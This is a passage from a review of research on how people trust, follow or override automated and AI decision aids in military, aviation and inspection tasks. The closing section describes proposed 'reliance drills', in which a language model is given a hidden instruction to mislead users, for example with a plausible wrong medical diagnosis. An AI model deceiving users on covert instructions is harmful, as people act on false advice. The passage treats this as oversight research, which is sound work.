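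Yang and colleagues found two influences that the tally leaves out. Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by how things turned out, and the contrast effect is the tendency to judge an experience against what came before it. In the model, ten successes followed by a failure produce the same trust as a failure followed by ten successes.

### Three patterns of trust

Chung and Yang applied the model to their 130 participants, who rated their trust after each of 100 trials. They then sorted people using two numbers, the average logarithm of a person's ratings and the model's average error in predicting them. Three groups emerged, as they had in Guo and Yang's smaller sample:

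| | Bayesian decision makers | Disbelievers | Oscillators |
|---|---|---|---|
| **People** | 91 | 25 | 14 |
| **Followed the detector unchecked** | 42% | 18% | 40% |
| **Checked the photographs** | 51% | 78% | 54% |
| **Tracking score (out of 1,000)** | 695 | 562 | 712 |
| **Detection score (out of 500)** | 387 | 402 | 375 |
| **Model's average error** | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| **Trust before the first trial (calculated)** | 0.64 | 0.18 | 0.52 |
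| **Trust after 100 trials at 70% reliability (calculated)** | 0.68 | 0.16 | 0.54 |

The last two rows come from putting each group's average fitted values into the formula, so they describe a hypothetical average member of each group.

People were classed as "Bayesian decision makers", the largest group, if the model predicted their ratings well and their trust wasn't very low. The name is generous, because someone who gave nearly the same middling rating 100 times would qualify without learning anything. The group's average values imply that trust rose by only about three points over the session at 70% reliability and by less than one at 62%. Oscillators are even harder to interpret, because the group consists of people whose ratings the model failed to predict. Some may have reacted strongly to the latest trial, and others may have used the scale carelessly.

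The disbelievers, the most distinct group, followed the detector blindly least often, and their extra checking seems to have lost them more points than it gained. Compared with the largest group, they checked 27 more trials in 100 and scored 14 more detection points (a difference that could be chance) but 133 fewer tracking points. Their tracking may have been worse for other reasons, but even if checking caused only a small part of that loss, it would outweigh the gain in detection. The same habit could have been worthwhile in a task with a higher penalty for missing a threat.

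Chung and Yang also tried to predict a person's group from a questionnaire completed beforehand. Of the 28 characteristics they measured, seven differed between the groups: positive mood, extraversion, neuroticism, intellect (having wide interests and imagination), belief in distinct gender roles, expecting technology to improve one's performance, and expecting automation to be nearly perfect. Disbelievers tended to be more neurotic and to expect less of automation. Oscillators scored higher on most of the others.

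Using these seven characteristics, a decision tree put 70% of people in the right group. Labeling everyone a Bayesian decision maker would have been just as accurate, since 91 of the 130 participants (70%) were in that group. The tree did identify 88% of the disbelievers and all the oscillators in the test sample, whom that rule would have missed, but it must then have misclassified more than 30% of the Bayesian decision makers.

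Even that performance may not carry over to new people. The test sample was a fifth of the participants, about 26 people, and the researchers had already used those people's data to help choose the seven characteristics. With 28 comparisons, one or two differences would probably appear by chance, and none of the seven would remain statistically significant after a strict correction for this. The evidence is no firmer than it was for the attitude scales in the robot patrol study, and an organisation shouldn't use either the characteristics or the scales to select operators.

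### Twenty-four hours awake

The students' sessions lasted about an hour. Smith and colleagues studied a much longer stretch of work with 41 active-duty military personnel trained to search sonar images for threats on the seabed. They analysed data from only 36 because they couldn't confirm that the other five had stayed awake throughout. Each person did four searches of up to three hours, starting at 7 a.m., 6 p.m., 12:30 a.m. and 7 a.m. the next day.

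In three of the searches, an aid drew dashed circles around possible targets, and the participant clicked to accept or reject each one. The other search, in the first morning or evening, was unaided. For security reasons, the researchers don't disclose how accurate the circles were. They say that the aid found targets and raised false alarms at rates typical of systems in service, and that it behaved the same way in every session.

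| | Rested, no aid | Rested, with aid | 12:30 a.m., with aid | 7 a.m. next day, with aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Time taken (minutes)** | 89 | 103 | 84 | 73 |
| **Targets found** | 79% | 79% | 81% | 78% |
| **Sensitivity (A′)** | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| **Misuse** | – | 27% | 21% | 23% |
| **Disuse** | – | 22% | 17% | 19% |
| **Confidence in false alarms (1–5)** | 2.17 | 2.11 | 2.19 | 2.46 |
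| **Match between confidence and accuracy** | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| **Trust in the aid (1–7)** | – | 3.40 | 3.20 | 2.91 |

By the last session, participants rated themselves as sleepy and making some effort to stay alert (about 8 out of 9 on average), yet they found as many targets as before and did so half an hour faster than in the rested session with the aid. The sensitivity scores are low (0.5 is chance) partly because the researchers counted a correct rejection only when a participant correctly labelled another type of target or rejected a wrong circle. Participants got no credit for correctly passing over harmless seabed.

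Participants became worse at judging their own performance. The match between confidence and accuracy in the table fell from 0.75 to 0.70. This measure is roughly the chance that a correct detection received a higher confidence rating than a false alarm, so 0.5 would mean that confidence did not distinguish the two. Participants remained as confident as before in their correct detections but became more confident in their false alarms. The change is small, but commanders use these ratings to decide what to send to investigate or destroy an object, so a confident mistake can waste a mission.

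The amount of misuse and disuse is harder to assess. There is moderately good evidence that disuse stayed level. Smith and colleagues report no change in misuse, but their Bayes factor, which compares how well the data fit a change and no change, was almost exactly 1, so the data support neither. The disuse measure is also coarse, because each search contained only five targets of the kind the aid was looking for, so a participant who rejected a single correct circle had a disuse score of at least 20%.

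These results also can't show that the aid protected tired people from mistakes, because nobody searched without it at night. The aid had made no detectable difference to accuracy when participants were rested. In an earlier experiment by the same group, trained operators kept up their performance through a similar night without an aid. The researchers think expertise and practice explain the result better than the aid does.

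Fatigue and experience increased together, so either could have lowered trust. The researchers favour fatigue because participants' ratings of how familiar they were with the aid didn't change. This is weak evidence, since familiarity was measured with a single question and people can learn about an aid's faults without feeling more familiar with it. By the last session, participants had dealt with many more false circles. The fall in trust had no visible effect on which circles they accepted.

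### Noticing that an aid has got worse

Guo and Yang's model assumes that an aid's reliability never changes. In practice it may change, for instance if a sensor deteriorates, and a long record of good performance can then hide the decline. Suppose an aid judges 54 of its first 60 cases correctly, and its reliability then drops from 90% to 80%. After 20 more cases, it will have been right in about 70 of 80, so an operator who averages over all of them would estimate its reliability at about 87.5%.

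In *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids*, Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined how far an aid's reliability has to fall before people report it. In an industrial task that involved no threats, sixty people inspected smartphone screens for scratches with an aid that was right either 75% or 90% of the time during training. Over the next 100 trials, its reliability stayed the same or fell by 5 or 10 percentage points. Participants checked its individual judgments and pressed a "Failure" button if they thought it had become less reliable overall.

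The researchers fitted a curve relating the size of the drop to the chance that a participant had pressed the button:

P(reported) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b × drop))

The values of a and b depend on the aid's initial reliability and on how many trials the participant has watched. The chance reaches 50% when the drop equals −a/b, which gives these thresholds in percentage points:

| Trials watched | Aid initially 75% reliable | Aid initially 90% reliable |
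|---|---|---|
| **20** | 18.2 | 15.7 |
| **40** | 10.1 | 9.7 |
| **60** | 6.4 | 7.1 |
| **80** | 4.1 | 5.6 |
| **100** | 2.5 | 4.6 |

The thresholds for 20 trials are extrapolations, since no drop in the experiment exceeded 10 points. For a 10-point drop, the curves give only about a 14% chance of a report within 20 trials. This slowness is understandable, because a fall from 90% to 80% raises the expected number of errors in 20 trials only from two to four, and an aid that is still 90% reliable would make four or more errors about 13% of the time.

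After 80 trials or more, people needed a larger drop in reliability to report a failure in the aid that started at 90% than in the one that started at 75%. Tan and colleagues suggest that a good start makes people dismiss early errors as random. Yet people were better at telling a real decline from none in the better aid. With no drop, the fitted curves imply that a typical participant had a 31% chance of wrongly reporting a failure in the poorer aid within 100 trials, compared with 9% for the better one. When reliability fell by 5 points, the chances of reporting a failure rose to 68% for the poorer aid and 55% for the better one. People may have done better with the 90% aid because a rise from 10 errors to 15 in 100 trials is more noticeable than a rise from 25 to 30.

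Tan's participants had been told to look for a decline and were checking the aid's work. Operators who follow most advice without checking it, and don't learn the outcome, would take longer to notice a decline. If they check one case in five, they need 100 trials to collect the evidence that Tan's participants had after 20.

### What an average reliance score hides

In the last quarter of Schuler and Yang's experiment, students followed an average of 54% of alarms unchecked, but few individual students did anything of the kind:

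| Students (out of 41) who | Trials 1–25 | Trials 76–100 |
|---|---|---|
| **Followed over 90% of alarms unchecked** | 4 | 16 |
| **Followed under 10% of alarms unchecked** | 19 | 15 |
| **Followed over 90% of all-clears unchecked** | 8 | 20 |
| **Followed under 10% of all-clears unchecked** | 9 | 6 |

Only ten students fell between the two extremes for alarms by the end. Each quarter averaged only seven or eight alarms, so some students may have landed at an extreme by chance, but the split is too wide for chance to explain. The split also makes sense given the scoring, because a student who finds that checking lowers their score has no reason to check half the time.

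Schuler and Yang point out that the averages were moving towards the shares of alarms and all-clears that were correct (70% and 84%, respectively). A researcher who saw only the averages might conclude that students were matching probabilities, when most had adopted a fixed policy.

An average misuse rate would be just as misleading for such a group, because making the photographs easier to check would help only the students who don't already check them. The other students' low scores for unchecked compliance don't show that they disagree with the detector, since they may check the photographs and then report the threat.

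Tan's participants also differed widely in how readily they reported a failure. When the 75% aid had not declined, a typical participant had a 31% chance of making a false report within 100 trials. The fitted model puts that chance at 75% for someone one standard deviation readier to report and 6% for someone one standard deviation more reluctant. A warning that errors are often random might help the person who reports readily but make the reluctant person even slower to notice a real fault.

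An average can also stay the same while individuals change in opposite directions. If half the personnel in the undersea experiment had rejected one more correct circle when tired and the other half one fewer, average disuse would not have changed.

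## Do the results hold for trained operators and real systems?

Trained people make the same kinds of error as students but at different rates, sometimes higher and sometimes lower. Airport screeners and military sonar searchers, for example, overrode some right advice and accepted some wrong advice. An error rate measured with students is therefore a poor guide to how often a soldier or screener will err. It is also uncertain how well operators' trust ratings reflect their behaviour, and whether people treat a scripted aid as they would a system in service.

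### West Point cadets and the public

In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 members of the public. The cadets, who took part in May 2025, were future Army officers. They had basic military training but had not yet worked as operators, so they fall somewhere between students and professionals. The public sample came from a 2022 survey by Horowitz and Kahn of 9,000 adults in nine countries. To make the groups more alike, the researchers kept only survey respondents who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

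Participants judged whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's by the taper of its wings and the shape of its wing tips and tail. They practised on five aircraft with feedback, then judged ten more with a limit of 10 or 7 seconds each. After most first answers, an adviser gave an opinion, and participants could keep or change their answer. The adviser was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and the experimenters described it as either extensively tested or still undergoing testing. They randomized whether the advice was right.

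Kahn and colleagues counted "automation bias" when a participant switched to the AI's wrong answer, and "algorithm aversion" when a participant did not follow its right answer. They used only the five easier trials, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice.

| | West Point cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| **Men** | 72% | 43% |
| **Accuracy in practice** | 77% | 52% |
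| **Score for knowledge of AI (0–1)** | 0.53 | 0.27 |
| **Automation bias, share of all easy trials with AI advice** | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| **Automation bias, predicted rate when the AI was wrong** | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| **Algorithm aversion, share of all easy trials with AI advice** | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The two rows for automation bias describe the same behaviour. The lower figures include trials on which the AI was right and nobody could make the error, so the higher figures are closer to the misuse rates in other experiments. The higher figures also take account of age, sex, practice accuracy and participants' background in and attitudes to AI. The 95% confidence intervals (4.4% to 12.1% for cadets and 15.0% to 21.3% for the public) don't overlap, so the difference between the groups is unlikely to be due to chance.

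It is much less clear that military education caused it. The public's practice accuracy was 52%, about what guessing would give, even though they had no time limit and learned after each trial whether they had been right. Many of them probably hadn't understood the task or weren't trying, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The researchers controlled for practice accuracy, but a score out of five is a crude measure of skill. If every member of the public had been guessing, luck alone would have given their scores a standard deviation of 0.22, and the actual standard deviation was 0.25. The scores therefore reflect mostly luck, and controlling for them can't remove much of the effect of skill.

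Kahn and colleagues suggest that cadets' training, including their education in AI, may explain the result, though they say they can't prove it. Their own analysis offers little support for the part about AI, because participants who knew more about AI or had more experience with it were no less likely to follow wrong advice after controlling for group. The groups also differed in nationality and answered three years apart, and many people became more familiar with AI in that time. The researchers argue that this matters little because the aircraft task requires no technical knowledge, but familiarity could still affect how readily someone believes an algorithm.

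### What the aversion figures leave out

The similar rates of algorithm aversion can't establish that cadets and the public rejected correct advice equally often, or that they did so far more often than they accepted wrong advice. Kahn and colleagues recorded 229 cases of aversion among cadets in 516 trials. If the AI was right on about half of those trials, cadets were counted as rejecting correct advice on roughly 229 of 258, or 89%. For all of these to be real rejections, the cadets' first answers would have had to be wrong on at least 89% of the trials where the AI was right, yet the same cadets were right on 77% of practice trials.

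This is probably because the figure includes people who agreed with the AI from the start. A cadet who correctly identifies an enemy aircraft and keeps that answer after the AI confirms it seems to count as averse, because the cadet has not switched. The researchers acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust from confidence in one's first answer, but most of these participants probably never disagreed with the AI.

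The cadets' low misuse is ambiguous without a usable figure for disuse. They changed their answers less often overall (on 14% of advised trials, compared with 23% for the public), and a person who rarely changes an answer will rarely be misled. This habit did not hurt their accuracy here, because an adviser that is right half the time on a two-way choice gives no information, and someone who is right 77% of the time should ignore it. With an adviser that was right 95% of the time, the same habit would lead to many avoidable errors.

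The counts offer slight evidence that the cadets were also more selective. Assuming an even split between right and wrong advice, cadets switched to the right answer on about 11% of the trials with right advice and the public on about 10%, even though the cadets probably had fewer mistakes to correct. But the cadets' figure rests on only 29 trials. If the AI had been right on 246 trials instead of 258, that figure would drop to 7%. Publishing each group's switch rates when the AI contradicted right answers and when it contradicted wrong ones would settle whether the cadets were more selective.

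Cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested, whereas the description made almost no difference to the young, university-educated public. Kahn and colleagues treat this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. It is sensible to consider how well a system has been tested, but in this experiment the description was unrelated to how often the adviser was right. The result therefore shows that the cadets would use such information, but not that their reliance matched the adviser's accuracy.

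### When a map and an officer disagree

In 2002 a Russian passenger jet and a cargo plane collided in mid-air after automated systems told one crew to descend and the other to climb. The first crew obeyed, but the second followed an air traffic controller's instruction to descend. Pearson, Welk and colleagues (2016) cite this accident in *Differences in Trust between Human and Automated Decision Aids* as a reason to study what people do when a human and a machine give conflicting advice.

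Their task came from an earlier experiment by Lyons and Stokes (2012), in *Human–Human Reliance in the Context of Automation*. The participant leads a military convoy through a hostile city and must choose the safest of three routes. A map shows past bomb attacks and enemy territory, and one route clearly has the fewest attacks and the least enemy territory nearby. In a 30-second video, an intelligence officer recommends a different route based on separate information. Neither the map nor the officer supports the third route.

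Lyons and Stokes found that people relied more on the automated tool when the risk was higher. Pearson and colleagues questioned this result because the study had only 40 participants and the officer's recommendations may have been inconsistent across trials. They tested 126 North Carolina State University students, whose average age was 19 and who took part online for course credit. Students who thought the situation was riskier trusted the officer more, and those who reported a higher workload trusted the map less. But the students did not choose the officer's route significantly more often than the map's.

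The two experiments conflict less than they seem to, because they measured different things. Lyons and Stokes varied the risk and recorded which route people took. Pearson and colleagues asked students afterwards how risky the situation had felt, and found a link between those answers and trust ratings. A student who had just sided with the officer might well have rated him more highly for that reason. The workload ratings were also unreliable, since answers to the different questions on the scale barely correlated with one another.

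*Leading the Convoy* compares what appear to be the same 126 students with 29 special operations members (average age 38) attending a course at a US Army base. A larger share of the special operations group took the route that neither source recommended. They also saw less risk in the situation and reported a much lower workload (32 versus 46 on the NASA scale). The groups did not differ significantly in the shares who followed the map or the officer.

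Each person made only one choice, so the finding depends on 29 decisions. If one member of the military group had taken a recommended route instead, the difference would not have met the researchers' threshold for significance. The groups were also 19 years apart in age, so any effect of combat experience can't be separated from an effect of age.

It is hard to say whether the special operations members were right to choose the third route. On the evidence displayed, it was worse than the route indicated by the map, and the officer didn't support it. But someone who has led real convoys may notice things about a street plan that the designers did not intend as clues, or may have learned to avoid the obvious road. The experimenters didn't score the routes against a known outcome, so the choice counts as independence but can't be classed as disuse.

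### Why experts should rely on an aid differently

Training can increase or decrease reliance. Certified airport screeners followed an X-ray aid more than students did, while the special operations members seem to have followed their advisers less. One reason for such differences is that training improves people's own judgment, so they should give an aid less weight. An expert who reasons exactly as a novice does should therefore comply with the same aid less often.

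Professionals may also make different assumptions about how harmful each kind of error is. They learn from experience which errors a particular kind of machine tends to make, and that knowledge may be wrong for the simulated aid.

Compliance and misuse rates from student samples therefore shouldn't carry over to professionals, even if the psychology is the same. General tendencies, such as giving every aid a moderate weight or accepting more advice when checking takes more time or effort, are more likely to carry over. To test one of these tendencies in professionals, an experimenter needs to measure their accuracy without the aid as well as their responses to its advice. The convoy task doesn't measure unaided accuracy, and the cadet study measures it in only five practice trials.

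### What pilots report and what they do

Questionnaires are easier to give to busy professionals than long experiments, so it would be convenient if the answers predicted behaviour. In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) tested whether they do with 17 active-duty US Army aviators, who averaged nearly 2,200 flight hours. In each of four five-minute trials in a flight simulation, which involved no threat analysis, an aviator had to track a target, manage resources, monitor systems and handle communications at the same time.

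The aviators could hand any of the four jobs to an automated system at any time, and the system prompted them to do so if their performance dropped too far. The researchers varied how quickly and precisely the automation worked to set its reliability at 70% in two trials and 90% in the others. The aviators rated their general readiness to trust automation before the trials, then rated their trust in this system after each one.

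Aviators who were more inclined to trust automation in general also rated this system higher. Neither measure predicted how long they left the automation on, whether they switched it on themselves or whether they accepted a prompt. Their use of the automation depended far more on the task. They chose to hand over resource management in 87% of trials and tracking in 75%, but communications and system monitoring in about 36%. They were also more likely to accept a prompt when their workload was high.

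A sample of 17 is too small to rule out a link between trust and use. Even if the true correlation between the aviators' general trust and their use of automation were 0.5, a strong correlation, a study of this size would fail to detect it almost half the time. The result is better treated as a reason not to rely on trust ratings alone to predict what operators will do. This also applies to the robot patrol study, in which ratings were the only evidence of reliance.

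The aviators used the 70% and 90% versions about equally. Ranes and colleagues suggest that both may have seemed good enough to aviators with three other jobs to do. Five minutes may also have been too short for them to notice the difference. We can learn little from their use of the automation about how they would respond to advice about a threat, because handing over a steering task is a different decision from accepting a verdict that someone is hostile. An aviator can see automated tracking drift off target and take over, but there may be no sign that a "Clear" is wrong until it is too late.

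### A real cockpit with a scripted adviser

*Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust* (Scielzo and Lin, 2025) used a task closer to a military threat judgment. Scielzo and Lin tested 14 military pilots and 14 people with almost no flying experience in an F-16 training simulator. Each participant flew four missions against enemy air defences while directing four uncrewed aircraft from a tablet in the cockpit. In each mission, the uncrewed aircraft detected five possible targets, some of them decoys, and the tablet showed a confidence score for each. A score above 80% counted as a recommendation to attack.

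Participants could open the readings from the individual aircraft to check the combined score. After they attacked a target or dismissed it as a decoy, they learned from a report whether they had been right. To raise the workload, some of the fishing boats in the area turned hostile in two missions, and participants had to steer around them. An experimenter at a control station decided whether each score would be accurate, so the aid was still scripted.

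Participants rated their trust at 3.82 out of 5 in missions where the recommendations were good or began well, and at 2.37 in the others. They also followed more of the recommendations in the better missions. Unlike the participants in the drone experiments, who had neither feedback nor a way to check the advice, these participants had both and evidently noticed when the advice was poor. They still identified fewer targets correctly in the missions with bad recommendations.

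Scielzo and Lin conclude that the aid's performance at the start of a mission anchored people's trust, which then changed little. According to the paper's text, the mission that began well had three good recommendations followed by two bad ones, and its counterpart had three bad ones followed by two good ones. The mission with the better start therefore also had more good advice in total, which could by itself explain the higher trust. The published schedule also doesn't match this description for two of the four missions, so the result needs to be replicated before anyone uses it to design a cockpit.

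In this experiment, scores on a trust questionnaire after each mission correlated at 0.48 with the share of recommendations that participants followed. That is compatible with the aviators' results, because when an aid is good in one mission and bad in the next, trust and compliance will both rise and fall with it, even if the people who trust it most aren't the ones who follow it most. The trust ratings that participants entered during the missions did not correlate significantly with performance.

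Novices and pilots flew the same missions, so comparing their compliance could have helped show whether novices behave like professionals, but Scielzo and Lin don't report compliance separately for each group. The pilots were readier to trust technology in general (3.96 versus 3.58 out of 5) and were about 17 years older on average. Both researchers work for CAE USA, a simulation and training company that paid for the study, so an independent replication would be especially useful.

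### Taking failures from the field into the laboratory

A realistic cockpit doesn't make the advice realistic. In most scripted experiments, the aid's errors fall on cases that the experimenter picked or drew at random, while a real system tends to fail where its sensors or software are weak. Those may be the same cases that people find hard. In this invented example, an aid makes ten errors in 100 images, and a person working alone would judge 95% of clear images and 60% of murky ones correctly:

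| | Errors on 80 clear images | Errors on 20 murky images | Errors the person could catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Errors scattered at random** | 8 | 2 | 8.8 out of 10 |
| **Errors mostly on murky images** | 2 | 8 | 6.7 out of 10 |

Although the aid is 90% reliable and the person equally skilled and careful in both cases, an experiment with scattered errors would make human checking look more effective than it would be with the second aid.

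A research team at the US Army's Armaments Center has tried to get around this by watching equipment fail in exercises and then reproducing the failures. *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems* (Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes their work with 114 soldiers at six kinds of event, mostly with armed drones and armed four-legged robots. The work began with a table-top wargame. The researchers also lived alongside soldiers for a month, from before they trained on new equipment until after they used it in mock battles, and recorded them with body cameras and microphones.

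The team then built a virtual battlefield for 26 soldiers using the terrain and scenarios from the wargame. They included difficulties and errors that soldiers and machines had run into during the wargame and the mock battles. This keeps the main advantage of a simulation, that every participant can face the same failure at the same moment, while using failures that have happened before. The team measured soldiers' performance and reliance on the equipment but hasn't yet reported the reliance results. The systems were weapons that soldiers operate, so only some of the findings may apply to aids that give advice.

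Equipment also failed in the field, a possibility that designers of advice experiments rarely consider. One live-fire exercise ended when all three drones had broken. In another, a robot malfunctioned and only four of the six soldiers could finish a round of practice. How much people rely on a system in service may depend as much on whether it works that day as on how often its judgments are right.

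The team also had trouble writing a trust questionnaire for soldiers. They wanted it to ask about combat, such as whether a soldier would choose the AI or a "battle buddy" for covering fire. When they analysed the answers, the questions formed four clusters, one of which made little sense, and they concluded that this version may not be a clear measure of trust. Asking about realistic situations may therefore not be enough to make a questionnaire measure what its designers intended.

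Language models are also hard to simulate, because they can explain a wrong answer fluently and may respond differently to each user, which experimenters can hardly script in advance. In a 2025 study by Singh and others, security analysts used language models in a working cyber-defence centre over a long period. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) describes the analysts as using the models more to make sense of events and gather context than to reach a final verdict. If that is typical, counting how often analysts accept or override a model's verdict would miss much of the models' influence, which would come earlier, when analysts decide what the evidence means.

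Workload on duty is just as hard to reproduce. Kahn and colleagues mention a US Army corps that matched the performance of an Iraq War targeting cell of more than 2,000 staff with 20 people and an AI targeting system. Each of those 20 presumably has far more to check. Conklin and colleagues propose that a submarine's own data, such as its depth and the number of vessels nearby, could predict when its crew will review cyber alerts poorly. They call this a hypothesis and haven't tested it.

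### Putting deliberate errors into advice at work

The most direct way to learn how operators treat a system in service would be to make it give wrong advice and see who notices. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes that organisations do this routinely, and compares such drills to the fake scam emails that companies send their own staff. Airports already do something similar when they insert images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage, although that tests whether screeners find threats, not whether they believe an aid.

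In a reliance drill, an investigator first chooses a kind of mistake to plant that is serious enough to matter but not so obvious that everyone spots it. The investigator then weighs the risks, runs the drill, checks for harm and helps anyone who accepted the bad advice. With a language model, the investigator can plant a mistake just by adding a hidden instruction to mislead the user. In an example from Hunter and colleagues, a model that usually answers a medical question correctly gives a wrong diagnosis with a plausible explanation.

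An unannounced drill is more realistic but more dangerous, because a planted error could lead to a real one if the investigator can't step in quickly enough. Hunter and colleagues would therefore keep military drills out of live operations. In their example, command-and-control operators in a long training exercise receive AI analyses with errors that range from slight to potentially lethal, and have to catch the errors by comparing the analyses with other data. This protects the public but brings back the original difficulty, because operators know that nobody will die if they get it wrong.

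Drills could also make staff anxious that any message might be a trick. Some may start to reject good advice, and others may turn to AI tools that their employer doesn't monitor. Hunter and colleagues recommend explaining the purpose after each drill and watching for these effects. Someone would also have to test for under-reliance, since an operator who rejects everything would pass every drill.

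Hunter and colleagues define over-reliance as following AI advice on a problem that the person would have solved better alone, which is a fairer standard than counting every wrong recommendation accepted. But investigators can learn from a drill only that the person accepted the error, so they would also need to measure unaided performance at work, as they do in the laboratory.

A single drill is also weak evidence of how well an individual catches errors. Someone who catches only half of them will still pass a single drill half the time, and even someone who catches 80% has a 67% chance of missing at least one in five drills. In one example, Hunter and colleagues suggest planting an error in about one message in a thousand. At that rate, an operator who reviewed 100 messages a day would need about 50 working days to complete five drills. An organisation could measure a whole team's performance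 more quickly than any one member's, and would have less reason to single people out.

Reliance drills remain a proposal. Hunter and colleagues outline a trial in which at least 150 medical students would answer 50 to 100 difficult questions in an hour. One group would work alone, a second would get AI advice, and a third would get the same advice plus one or two planted errors with feedback. The drills would have worked, at least for students over an hour, if the third group later accepted fewer of the AI's real mistakes than the second without rejecting more of the AI's correct answers.
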